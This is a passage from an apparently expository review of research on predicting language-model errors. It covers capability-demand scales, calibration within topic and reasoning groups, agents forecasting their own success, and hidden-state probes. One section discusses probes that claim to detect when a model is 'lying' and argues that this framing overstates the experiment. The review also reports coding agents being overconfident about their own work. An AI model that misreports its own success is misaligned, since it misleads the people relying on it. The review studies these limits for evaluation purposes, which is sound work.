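Some of the predictor's success comes from distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly on one task and 50 of 100 on another. A predictor given only the task each question belongs to would have an AUROC of 0.74, even though it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either task. Zhou and colleagues' questions range from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, so the AUROC within a single task may be well below 0.84. Someone who uses a model for only one kind of work would need to test the predictor on that work.

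Features other than abilities can also predict many errors. Using only how unusual a question is (atypicality), how long it is (volume) and how hard its answer is to guess (unguessability), AUROC was 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. The other 16 scales did considerably better without these three, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.73.

The scales also overlap, since questions that demand a lot of abstraction usually also demand a lot of logic and critical thinking. Two of the correlations between scales are above 0.8. Zhou and colleagues reply that even a correlation of 0.8 allows for questions that are high on one scale and low on the other, and that the overlap partly reflects which benchmarks they chose. The overlap does little harm to prediction. Predictions from only six scales, counting unguessability as one, had an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks,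 almost as good as predictions from all 19. Overlap matters more for explanation, because if two demands nearly always rise together, the results can't show which of them caused a failure.

One of those six scales, judging what one knows, rates how far a question requires someone to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. The predictor relied on this scale more than on any other. Success fell steeply as this demand rose, and most models failed half the time somewhere between levels 3 and 4. But the scale rates the question, and a model's ability score is based on right and wrong answers, so a model with a high score may still state 95% confidence in its errors.

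### Why prediction is weaker for reasoning models

On new benchmarks, AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because the 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands untested and contain very few questions hard enough for the best models, which still often succeed at level 5. If a model rarely fails, the predictor has few failures to train on.

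Grading errors may add to the problem. The researchers checked 100 of the automatic grades by hand and found 98 correct. o1 got only 16% of the questions wrong, so a 2% error rate in grading could account for up to an eighth of its apparent failures. No rating of the questions' demands could predict those failures.

More hard questions would help with both problems, as Zhou and colleagues argue, but they haven't yet shown that this would restore the lost accuracy. Reasoning models may also fail for reasons that the 18 scales don't capture. Real tasks may differ more from the training data than the "new" benchmarks did. Six of the 20 benchmarks come from a single collection of tests about time, so when one benchmark was left out of training, similar ones may have stayed in.

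### Human categories and machine errors

The scales draw on research into human and animal minds as well as AI, and it isn't obvious that a language model's abilities divide in the same way. An alternative is to derive the categories from the results of many models. The ADeLe Team argues that this works badly for AI because it can't detect an ability that every current model has, or that every one lacks, since such an ability creates no differences between models. Earlier studies of this kind found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on the models and tests they used. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) falls between the two approaches, using results from a large set of models to estimate which of 28 skills each has mastered.

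The ADeLe Team's main defence of its categories is that the initial choice matters little if testers then check how well the categories predict each model's results. This is a good reason to trust the predictions. But if quite different lists of abilities would predict equally well, accurate predictions are weak evidence that a model has these 18 separate abilities.

Some evidence suggests that language models find the same tasks hard for reasons beyond the tasks' general difficulty. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) asked models to predict one column of a table from the others. Results varied so much between columns of the same table that success on some tasks in a field gave little assurance of success on others, which supports rating individual questions instead of relying on subject labels. But the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B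 were also more closely related to each other than to those of a conventional statistical method trained on the same data. Something besides a column's predictability therefore made some columns hard for both language models, and scales designed around human difficulty could miss it.

### Newer models

Researchers have since extended the profiles to 21 models, and the best now have abilities above 5 in every broad area. According to Microsoft's summary, GPT-5, like o1, improves on ordinary chat models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but still does worse as tasks become more demanding.

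Ability scores above 5 are uncertain because the test contains no questions rated higher. These scores depend on the shape of the fitted curve and on Zhou and colleagues' assumption that every model's success rate falls to zero by a hypothetical level 20. This assumed point has as much weight in the fit as all the real results combined. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, which would apply only to questions already rated 5 or above. Until testers have questions at those levels, the profiles are a better guide to where older and smaller models fail than to the limits of the strongest ones.

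### Adding tendencies to abilities

A model can also fail when it has every ability a question demands. If it answers too readily, it will invent replies to questions that have no answer, and if it is too cautious, it will decline questions it could have answered. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities. More of an ability never hurts in their model, but a propensity has to lie within a suitable range:

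chance of success = A × σ(a × (θ − low)) × σ(a × (high − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, and low and high are the limits of the range that suits the question. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) rises from 0 to 1. The parameter a sets how sharply success falls outside the range, and A scales the result so that it reaches 1 in the middle. If there is no upper limit, the formula reduces to the usual curve for an ability.

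The researchers wrote rubrics for four propensities: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering beyond one's knowledge. They instructed models to be cautious, neutral or overconfident and used 360 questions about short texts, half of them unanswerable from the text. Adding the rating for answering beyond one's knowledge to the 18 demand ratings raised the average AUROC by about 0.02, from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70.

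They repeated the comparison on six of the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues had used, with 12 models and three of the propensities, leaving out the colour preference. On familiar benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. On benchmarks left out of training, it was 0.019, and ten of the 12 models improved. The added ratings describe the questions, not the tendencies measured in each model, so part of this gain may come from describing the questions in more detail.

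## Does a model's confidence fall where its abilities are weak?

A model's confidence often falls too little on tasks it does badly, and sometimes it doesn't fall at all. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models were about as confident on LSAT logic puzzles as on SAT reading passages, although they got far more of the puzzles wrong. A tester can find such mismatches by grouping questions by the capability they test and comparing confidence with accuracy within each group.

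### Errors that cancel out between capabilities

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about dates and 100 about tax rules with exceptions. It gets 90% of the date questions right with 80% average confidence, and 60% of the tax questions right with 70% average confidence. Over all 200 questions, its average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so its net overconfidence is zero. But the model is underconfident by 10 points on dates and overconfident by 10 points on tax rules.

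ECE would reveal the problem if every date answer had 80% confidence and every tax answer 70%, because the two groups would fall into different bins. If the model gave 75% confidence for all 200 answers, ECE would be 0, even though the model would be 15 points underconfident on dates and 15 points overconfident on tax rules. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses constant confidence to make the same point, and adds that calibration always depends on a particular mix of questions. If 80% of a user's questions were about tax rules, accuracy would be 66%, and the same model would be 9 points overconfident.

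*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) gives a real example in which the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.02 for five subjects combined but higher for each subject alone. In virology, the worst of the five, it was 250% higher. The researchers also tested LLaMA-65B on the 57 subjects of MMLU and found that the combined ECE was lower than the ECE for most single subjects. The small number of questions per subject inflates ECE, which may explain part of this difference, but they saw the same pattern on another test with more questions in each group.

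Easy subjects can also hide poor calibration in hard ones, so *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives every domain equal weight when averaging. Calibration varies by language too. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that models trained mainly on English, such as Llama 3, were calibrated only in English. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them.

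### Calibration within overlapping groups

A confidence measure is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every one of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. The idea dates from 2018 and comes from research on fairness, where the groups were often defined by sex or race. The calibration error for a group g is

error(g) = Σᵥ P(confidence = v, given g) × (v − accuracy at v within g)²

A group's calibration error, error(g), is the reliability term of the Brier score calculated within that group. Multicalibration requires error(g) ≤ α/P(g) for every group, where α is the tolerance and P(g) is the group's share of all answers, so it allows larger errors in smaller groups.

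*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) notes that a tester can recalibrate each group separately if the groups don't overlap. But a question about medical regulation belongs to both law and medicine, and a correction that improves calibration on law may worsen it on medicine. The usual algorithm therefore makes one correction at a time. It finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest squared gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by its share of the answers, then replaces that confidence with the observed accuracy and searches again.

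Suppose 5% of all answers concern law and have 80% confidence, but only 60% of them are right. The algorithm lowers their confidence to 60%, which reduces the Brier score by 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002. Unlike temperature scaling of a single stated number, this adjustment can change the ranking of answers. For example, a law answer and a history answer that both had 80% confidence no longer tie.

In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied the method to P(True) scores from four older models. To form the groups, they asked a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerned mathematics. On law questions from MMLU, multicalibration cut the squared error from 0.126 to 0.009, which means the typical gap fell from about 36 percentage points to about 9. But a simple correction that used the same formula for every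 question cut the squared error to 0.010. Multicalibration did better on all 16 topics, but usually only slightly, so most of the original error was probably common to all the topics.

Grouping by topic can also be too coarse. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) multicalibrated the confidence of Qwen3-8B's answers by topic. Computer-security answers with 70 to 80% confidence then looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. The researchers split these answers by whether the model's chain of thought had considered several plausible answers. When it had, 50.0% of the answers were right, compared with 90.6% of the others. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

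Fedorova and colleagues therefore had a language model label each chain of thought, for example by whether it expressed uncertainty, revised a claim or checked a step. Adding groups based on these labels to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0% on four question sets. On three of the four sets, the reasoning groups alone worked better than the topic groups. For this model, how it reasoned was often a better guide to errors in its confidence than the subject of the question. The method needs answers that someone has already marked, and the corrections work best on the kind of questions used to fit them.

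### A grid of capability and confidence

A tester can place each capability in one of four categories based on the model's accuracy and average confidence. The figures in the table are made up.

| Category | Accuracy | Confidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and unsure | 45% | 50% | Send these questions to a person or a stronger model. The confidence already gives a warning. |
| Weak and sure | 60% | 95% | Check every answer, even the most confident, until training or recalibration has solved the problem. |
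| Strong and unsure | 95% | 60% | Recalibrate, or people will waste time checking right answers. |
| Strong and sure | 95% | 95% | Accept most answers, but expect an occasional confident error. |

The weak-and-sure category is the most dangerous because anyone who relies on the model's confidence will accept its errors in that category. The line between weak and strong depends on how much harm an error would do. The grid uses averages, so the tester still needs the AUROC for each capability.

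*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) counts confident errors by subject. GPT-4.1 mini had to answer 532 yes-or-no questions from 11 domains, and 21.1% of its answers were wrong but given with at least 80% confidence. A second prompt told the model to criticise its answer first and allowed it to abstain. This cut confident errors to 6.4% of all questions, but the model answered only 57.1% of them, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.9% to 67.4%.

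The new prompt improved the model's score by about 0.10 in medical epidemiology and social statistics, but worsened it by 0.04 to 0.06 in entertainment, literature and technical standards. The score is a version of the Brier score that treats an abstention as 50% confidence. The gain tended to be larger in domains where the model had made more errors (a rank correlation of 0.85) or more high-confidence errors (0.71). The uncertainty in the model's stated confidence had almost no correlation with the gain (−0.07).

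A tester who looked only at confidence would therefore not have known where to use the new prompt. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only 11 domains, and domains with many errors had more room to improve anyway.

### Where confidence separates right from wrong

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), the largest comparison by subject, tested the answers and stated confidence of 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions in six groups of subjects. Average AUROC was highest for applied and professional subjects (0.750) and lowest for natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). Low accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because confidence was most useful for finding errors in the applied group, where models got the lowest share of questions right (83%).

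*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) found a similar pattern. For all four models tested on trivia questions from six domains, confidence was least informative about correctness in science and technology.

Results for a single model are much less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, a difference that can't be seen in its overall score of 0.712. But this was the widest spread among the 33 models, so chance probably exaggerated it. When Cacioli split the questions at random into two halves, the typical correlation between a model's scores by subject in the two halves was only 0.16. Many of these models make few errors on MMLU, so a tester would need far more questions to measure how well one model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones in each subject.

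A model's AUROC can rise because it becomes less confident in its errors or because it stops making some of them. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771. The newer model corrected 83% of the older one's confident errors, but its confidence in those it didn't correct fell by less than three points. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but average confidence in the remaining ones fell from 89% to 81%. Only the Claude result is good evidence that the newer model is better at lowering its confidence where its abilities are weak.

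Programming languages allow a similar comparison, because models have seen far more code in some than in others. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 languages. The models were more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog, where their accuracy was low, while their confidence in Python and JavaScript was close to their accuracy or below it.

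The paper compares this with the tendency of unskilled people to overestimate themselves. A simpler explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% and confidence from 85% to 75%, underconfidence of 5 percentage points becomes overconfidence of 25, even though the model's confidence has fallen. The paper's main correlations don't show which explanation is right, because they use the difference between two measures of confidence instead of between confidence and accuracy.

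### Forecasting success before and during a task

Most of these studies measure confidence in an answer the model has already chosen. A model starting a long task needs to estimate its chance of success in advance, as P(IK) and ADeLe's outside predictor do for single questions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for such estimates on 1,140 Python programming tasks and separately had them attempt the tasks.

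Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC above 0.5. Newer and larger Llama and GPT models were not consistently better at forecasting their own success than older and smaller ones. Among Claude models, the more capable ones were steadily less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

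In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of paid work in a row. For each one, it forecast its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of $0.50 per offer. The model could see its earlier choices and results, along with an instruction to take particular note of past failures.

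By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices, and earned about nothing. All the models kept forecasting success rates above 50%, however often they had failed. Those that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer offers, since their AUROC improved only slightly. Being more selective can raise profits even without better forecasts. For example, if a model declines the half of the offers it is least sure of and can solve 65% of the rest, it earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = $0.15 per offer.

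The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, and their losses came mainly from forecasts that were too high. They generally accepted an offer when the forecast was above some threshold and declined it otherwise, and the thresholds fitted a preference for profit and an aversion to risk. Barkan and colleagues inferred both the thresholds and the risk aversion from these same choices, so the result shows only that the models chose consistently, and their thresholds may not have been the best ones. In RiskEval, by contrast, models almost never declined a question, even when the penalties for errors were very high.

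In the third experiment, ten models tried to fix bugs in real software, using up to 70 actions per task, and updated their forecasts after each action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten models, estimates made after finishing had a significantly higher AUROC than those made after the first action. Reasoning models did no better than the others on overconfidence or AUROC.

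### Coding agents that expect to succeed

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of a model worked on the task as an agent, able to read files, edit code and run commands. Other copies of the same model estimated its chance of success at different stages. Some saw only the task and the existing code, and others also reviewed the finished solution. The researchers told a third group to search the solution for bugs before estimating.

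| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after searching for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after searching for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

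Seeing the finished solution did not improve the ranking. AUROC was slightly lower after ordinary review than before the task for all three models, although with so few successes the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, a reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a failed solution, a one-line change that seemed to match the surrounding code. The copy searching for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the required information.

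The search for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but it may not have made GPT-5.2 Codex better at spotting failures. Its estimates fell by 11 points on solved tasks and 12 on failed ones, so ordinary recalibration would have done at least as well. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 5 points on solved tasks and 18 on failed ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 8 and 16. These larger drops on failed tasks suggest that the search found real problems, but the differences were not statistically significant. The search also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

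Estimates of success made while the agent was working fell as the task went on. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. But estimates fell by similar amounts whether the agent went on to succeed or fail, so a drop was not a useful signal to stop. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. The Sonnet models in the study by Barkan and colleagues became more confident over time, but they were judging their own work in progress, on easier tasks.

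All three of these agents are about a year old. The newer model that Khaitan and colleagues tested was better at ranking its chances of success, but it was tested on a different task, geometry conjectures, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress.

### Training models to recognise their limits

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose, before answering, whether to attempt a question or hand it to a stronger system. They used six open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. To label each question, they had the original model answer it five times. They counted the model as able to solve a mathematics problem if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were, because a correct guess is more likely on multiple choice.

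This kind of training can damage the ability that the model is supposed to assess. Yang and colleagues therefore retested each model's ability after training and judged its choices against the new results. The table gives figures for Qwen3-4B. The choice score is the average of the F1 scores for "attempt" and "delegate", so a model that always attempts scores at most 0.5. Ability is accuracy after training as a share of the original accuracy.

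| Training | Choice score, mathematics | Ability, mathematics | Choice score, science | Ability, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on the correct choice only | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Fine-tuning with the model's own explanations | 0.65 | 95% | 0.60 | 87% |
| Fine-tuning with a stronger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

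In reinforcement learning, the reward was +1 when the model's choice matched the label and −1 otherwise. Averaged over the six models, problem-solving ability after this training was 101% of its original level in mathematics and 102% in science. Fine-tuning on the correct choice alone reduced it to 34% in mathematics and 20% in science.

The reinforcement learning also penalised large departures from the original model, which may have protected its abilities. But when the researchers added such a penalty to fine-tuning for the two smallest Qwen models, the choice scores in mathematics were 0.63 and 0.66, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning. Preserving ability therefore doesn't explain the whole advantage. Reinforcement learning's advantage was smaller in science, and fine-tuning with explanations did slightly better for the 14-billion-weight model.

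One result again shows that a model can attempt about as many problems as it can solve while misjudging which ones, because the two kinds of error cancel out. After fine-tuning with a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its choices about whether to attempt a problem were right, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% were right.

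After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B was less likely to answer where it was weak. On a separate set of mathematics problems, it attempted 90.7% of the easiest and 5.8% of the hardest. The effect also carried over to programming, which the training had not covered. After training on science, the model's choice score in programming rose from 0.41 to 0.63, while its programming ability did not change.

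A model's confidence could fall where its abilities are weak because it has learned which problems are hard for language models in general. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared two Qwen models' choices on programming problems with the models' own success rates and with those of an unrelated model, OLMoE. The correlation between a Qwen model's choices and its own success rate was 0.22 to 0.32 with OLMoE's success rate held constant, while the correlation with OLMoE's success rate was only 0.04 to 0.09 with the Qwen model's own held constant. The choices therefore reflect something about the particular model, although a single other model's success rate is an imperfect measure of general difficulty.

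Better choices about which problems to pass on also made the small models more useful. Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% of a set of mathematics problems correctly, and a much larger Qwen model answered 86%. When the small model selected which problems to pass to the larger one, the two together answered 80% correctly, compared with 72% when the same number of problems were selected at random.

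## Do hidden states reveal errors that outputs do not?

Hidden states often separate right answers from wrong ones better than a model's stated confidence does, but they add much less to stronger output signals, such as agreement among repeated answers. Most studies read the hidden states with a probe, a small classifier that turns them into a confidence score. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about errors, but the outputs may contain the same information, so a tester also has to compare the probe with a good behavioural test on the same answers.

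### How to train and test a probe

The tester has the model answer questions with known answers, records its hidden states, and labels each answer right or wrong. Llama 2 7B computes 4,096 numbers for every token at each of its 32 layers, so a 20-token answer involves about 2.6 million numbers. The tester usually picks one layer and one token and fits a linear probe to the hidden state h found there:

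confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ + b)))

Training chooses the weights wⱼ and the constant b so that right answers get high confidence and wrong ones get low confidence.

The tester chooses which layer to probe using a separate set of questions. Early layers usually work poorly. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results from layers about 60 to 65% of the way through two reasoning models. The choice of token also matters. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city", the important token is "Canberra", not the last one. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports that probing the answer itself instead of the last token in Mistral 7B's responses raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

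A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit the labels of 1,000 answers perfectly even if the labels are random, so it should be judged only on new questions. All the answers to one question must also be in the same set, either training or test. If a model answers a question ten times and is always wrong, and those answers are divided between the two sets, the probe can label the test answers correctly just by recognising the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that a leak of this kind inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

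Testers also need baselines that don't use the hidden states. For example, a classifier that gets only word counts shows how much can be predicted from wording alone. Kumaran and colleagues ran this check with 202 features of wording and length. These features predicted whether the model would accept or change its own answer only slightly better than guessing (AUROC 0.564). Wording therefore could not explain the success of their probes.

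A probe can appear to detect errors when it only detects how the benchmark was built. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six collections of answers and found that in four of them, the prompt contained the correct answer. On one of these four, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the texts achieved an AUROC of 0.98 without access to a model.

They then tested 22 detection methods on the two collections in which models had answered freely. On HaluBench, only two methods, both probes trained on labelled answers, reliably beat guessing. The better one had an AUROC of about 0.91. On RAGTruth, where answers should stick to supplied documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

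Small samples may explain the failure on RAGTruth, because the study used only 500 of its answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained a probe on RAGTruth's own training set and did better. For two models that hallucinated in about 10% of their answers, the probe had an F1 of about 0.40, while flagging every answer would give about 0.18. This probe read the hidden states of a different model, which received only the finished text. Its success therefore came from information available in the text, although extracting it required a second language model.

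### From "true or false" to "right or wrong"

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) made the idea well known. Azaria and Mitchell gave two models 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained their probe, a small neural network called SAPLMA, on five topics and tested it on the sixth. With the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. When OPT-6.7B was asked whether the sentences were true, with a few examples in the prompt, its accuracy was only about 54%.

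The paper's title describes the model as lying, which overstates what the experiment tested. Most of the sentences came from tables of facts, and the model only read them. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B wrote itself, the probe was about 64% accurate, or 71% with a cut-off adjusted on some of those sentences.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced these results but criticised the sentences because the false ones came from random substitutions and were often absurd, such as a claim that zebras get around by flying. A language model's own errors are usually more plausible. They built more realistic tests and found that probes still had trouble with answers the model had generated. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that Azaria and Mitchell's probe, when trained on affirmative sentences, also failed on negated ones.

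Orgad and colleagues tested four models on ten sets of questions, using the models' own answers. Probes on the answer tokens found errors better than token probabilities or P(True) did. But a probe trained on one set of questions rarely did better than token probabilities on another set. Probes transferred mainly between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. The researchers concluded that models have several task-specific signals of correctness instead of one general signal. A probe trained on trivia may therefore be useless for finding errors in another kind of work.

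### Probes against stated confidence

Several studies from 2026 found that probes beat stated confidence. Xi and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B on four sets of 1,000 factual questions, with ten answers per question. Their probe read the hidden state between the chain of thought and the answer. It did better than stated confidence on all 24 comparisons of ECE, AUROC and Brier score, and its ECE was 5 to 38 times lower.

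The comparison isn't quite even, because the probe was trained on graded answers to 10,000 trivia questions, while the stated confidence didn't use any graded answers. Some of the difference in ECE could come from learning how accurate the model usually is. But Qwen3-14B got 73% of the trivia questions right and only 27% of those in another set, EntityQuestions, so a probe that had learned only the overall accuracy on trivia would have been badly overconfident on the second set. The actual probe's ECE on EntityQuestions was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for stated confidence. AUROC also rose, from 0.812 for stated confidence to 0.913 for the probe, and recalibrating the stated numbers with one formula could not have produced that increase.

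*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found the same advantage in five open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how much the best probe improved on the confidence the models stated after answering.

| Questions | Fall in ECE | Rise in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Logic | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.06 | 0.07 |

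In forecasting, a probe of a model's hidden states was also better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts with a stated probability of 93% were right only 70% of the time.

The gap may be smaller in stronger models. Kale could measure only stated confidence in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they stated it after answering mathematics questions, its average AUROC was 0.77. The average for open-weight models was 0.62, and a probe would have raised it only to about 0.69. This is weak evidence because the two groups made different errors, but it suggests that stated confidence in small models is poor enough to be easy for a probe to outperform.

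### Three measures on the same questions

Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, sampling agreement and a probe in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, which covered popular facts, obscure facts, SimpleQA, school mathematics, and easier and harder competition mathematics. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and most of their analysis in advance.

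One study measured stated confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five phrases, and a choice between answering and passing. Under a criterion set in advance, stated confidence would count as a stable property of the model only if every pair of formats had a correlation of at least 0.60. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and phrases, 0.25 between phrases and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices.

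One reason is that about 87% of the models' confidence ratings were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with anything. The ratings were also inconsistent with the models' choices about when to answer. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, so a model should answer whenever its confidence is above 2/3, but the models declined to answer 27% of the questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence.

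All three measures were available for 842 test questions, of which the models got 28% right. The table uses the phrases as the measure of stated confidence. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

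Stated confidence had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. Recalibration had pulled it towards the models' low accuracy, so it never rose above 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set. This made it well calibrated but not very informative. Sampling agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence and about 1.2 times that of the probe, though it needed ten answers to each question.

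Sampling agreement did better than the probe in this comparison. However, Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree, not whether an answer would be right, and they applied it to the hidden states before the model had written anything. The probe was therefore a way to estimate sampling agreement with less compute. A probe trained on correctness and applied at the answer might have done better.

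On average, the probe first became informative about 7% of the way through the network for factual questions and 28% for mathematics. A layer counted as informative if the probe's AUROC was at least 0.65 there and at the next depth tested. This early signal does not establish that the model has already looked up a fact by then. In 12 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, including 9 of the 11 factual ones, a classifier that saw only the question's words predicted disagreement at least as well as the probe. Some kinds of question are harder than others, and a classifier can use the wording to identify the kind.

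The probe may still have learned more than the wording. It beat the word counts at some deeper layer in all 24 combinations, although the study's rules excluded any combination where it didn't. The evidence is also limited because the models come from one family, the 842 questions cover only 10 of the 30 combinations, and the detailed search through the layers was not planned in advance.

### What hidden states add to good output signals

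A probe may be accurate by itself and still be of little use to a tester who already has the model's outputs. Li and colleagues, in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore measured the gain from adding hidden states to everything else:

gain = AUROC(outputs and hidden states) − AUROC(outputs only)

Their output baseline combined five kinds of information: which answer the model gave, the answer's length and format, its text, the wording of the prompt, and confidence signals, including token probabilities and agreement among samples. They trained one classifier on each kind and another to combine the five scores. For the comparison, they added a probe's score as a sixth.

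The researchers used two cybersecurity tasks, open recall and a multiple-choice test. In open recall, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gave its catalogue number. They counted an answer as an error if it contained a catalogue number that didn't exist.

| Model and task | Outputs only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, open recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
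| Llama 3.1 8B, open recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The probe alone did much better on open recall than on multiple choice, but it added much less on open recall, where the outputs alone already scored close to perfect. The same catalogue numbers could appear in both training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones the model tended to invent. For Qwen, the catalogue numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The experiment doesn't show how well a classifier would work on invented numbers it had never seen.

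For multiple choice, the first baseline included the text of the chosen option but not the rest of the model's response. Llama usually explained its choice, and adding the full response to the baseline reduced the hidden states' gain from 0.060 to 0.039, so part of what the probe seemed to add was already in the visible text. Qwen usually gave only a letter, so its gain hardly changed, falling from 0.029 to 0.028.

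When the multiple-choice baseline included the full response, hidden states closed 14 to 17% of the remaining distance to an AUROC of 1 for both models on both tasks. The two tasks are therefore more alike than the absolute gains suggest. An improvement from 0.989 to 0.991 may be too small to matter in practice, but it doesn't show that hidden states contain less information about open recall than about multiple choice.

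### How the baseline changes the verdict

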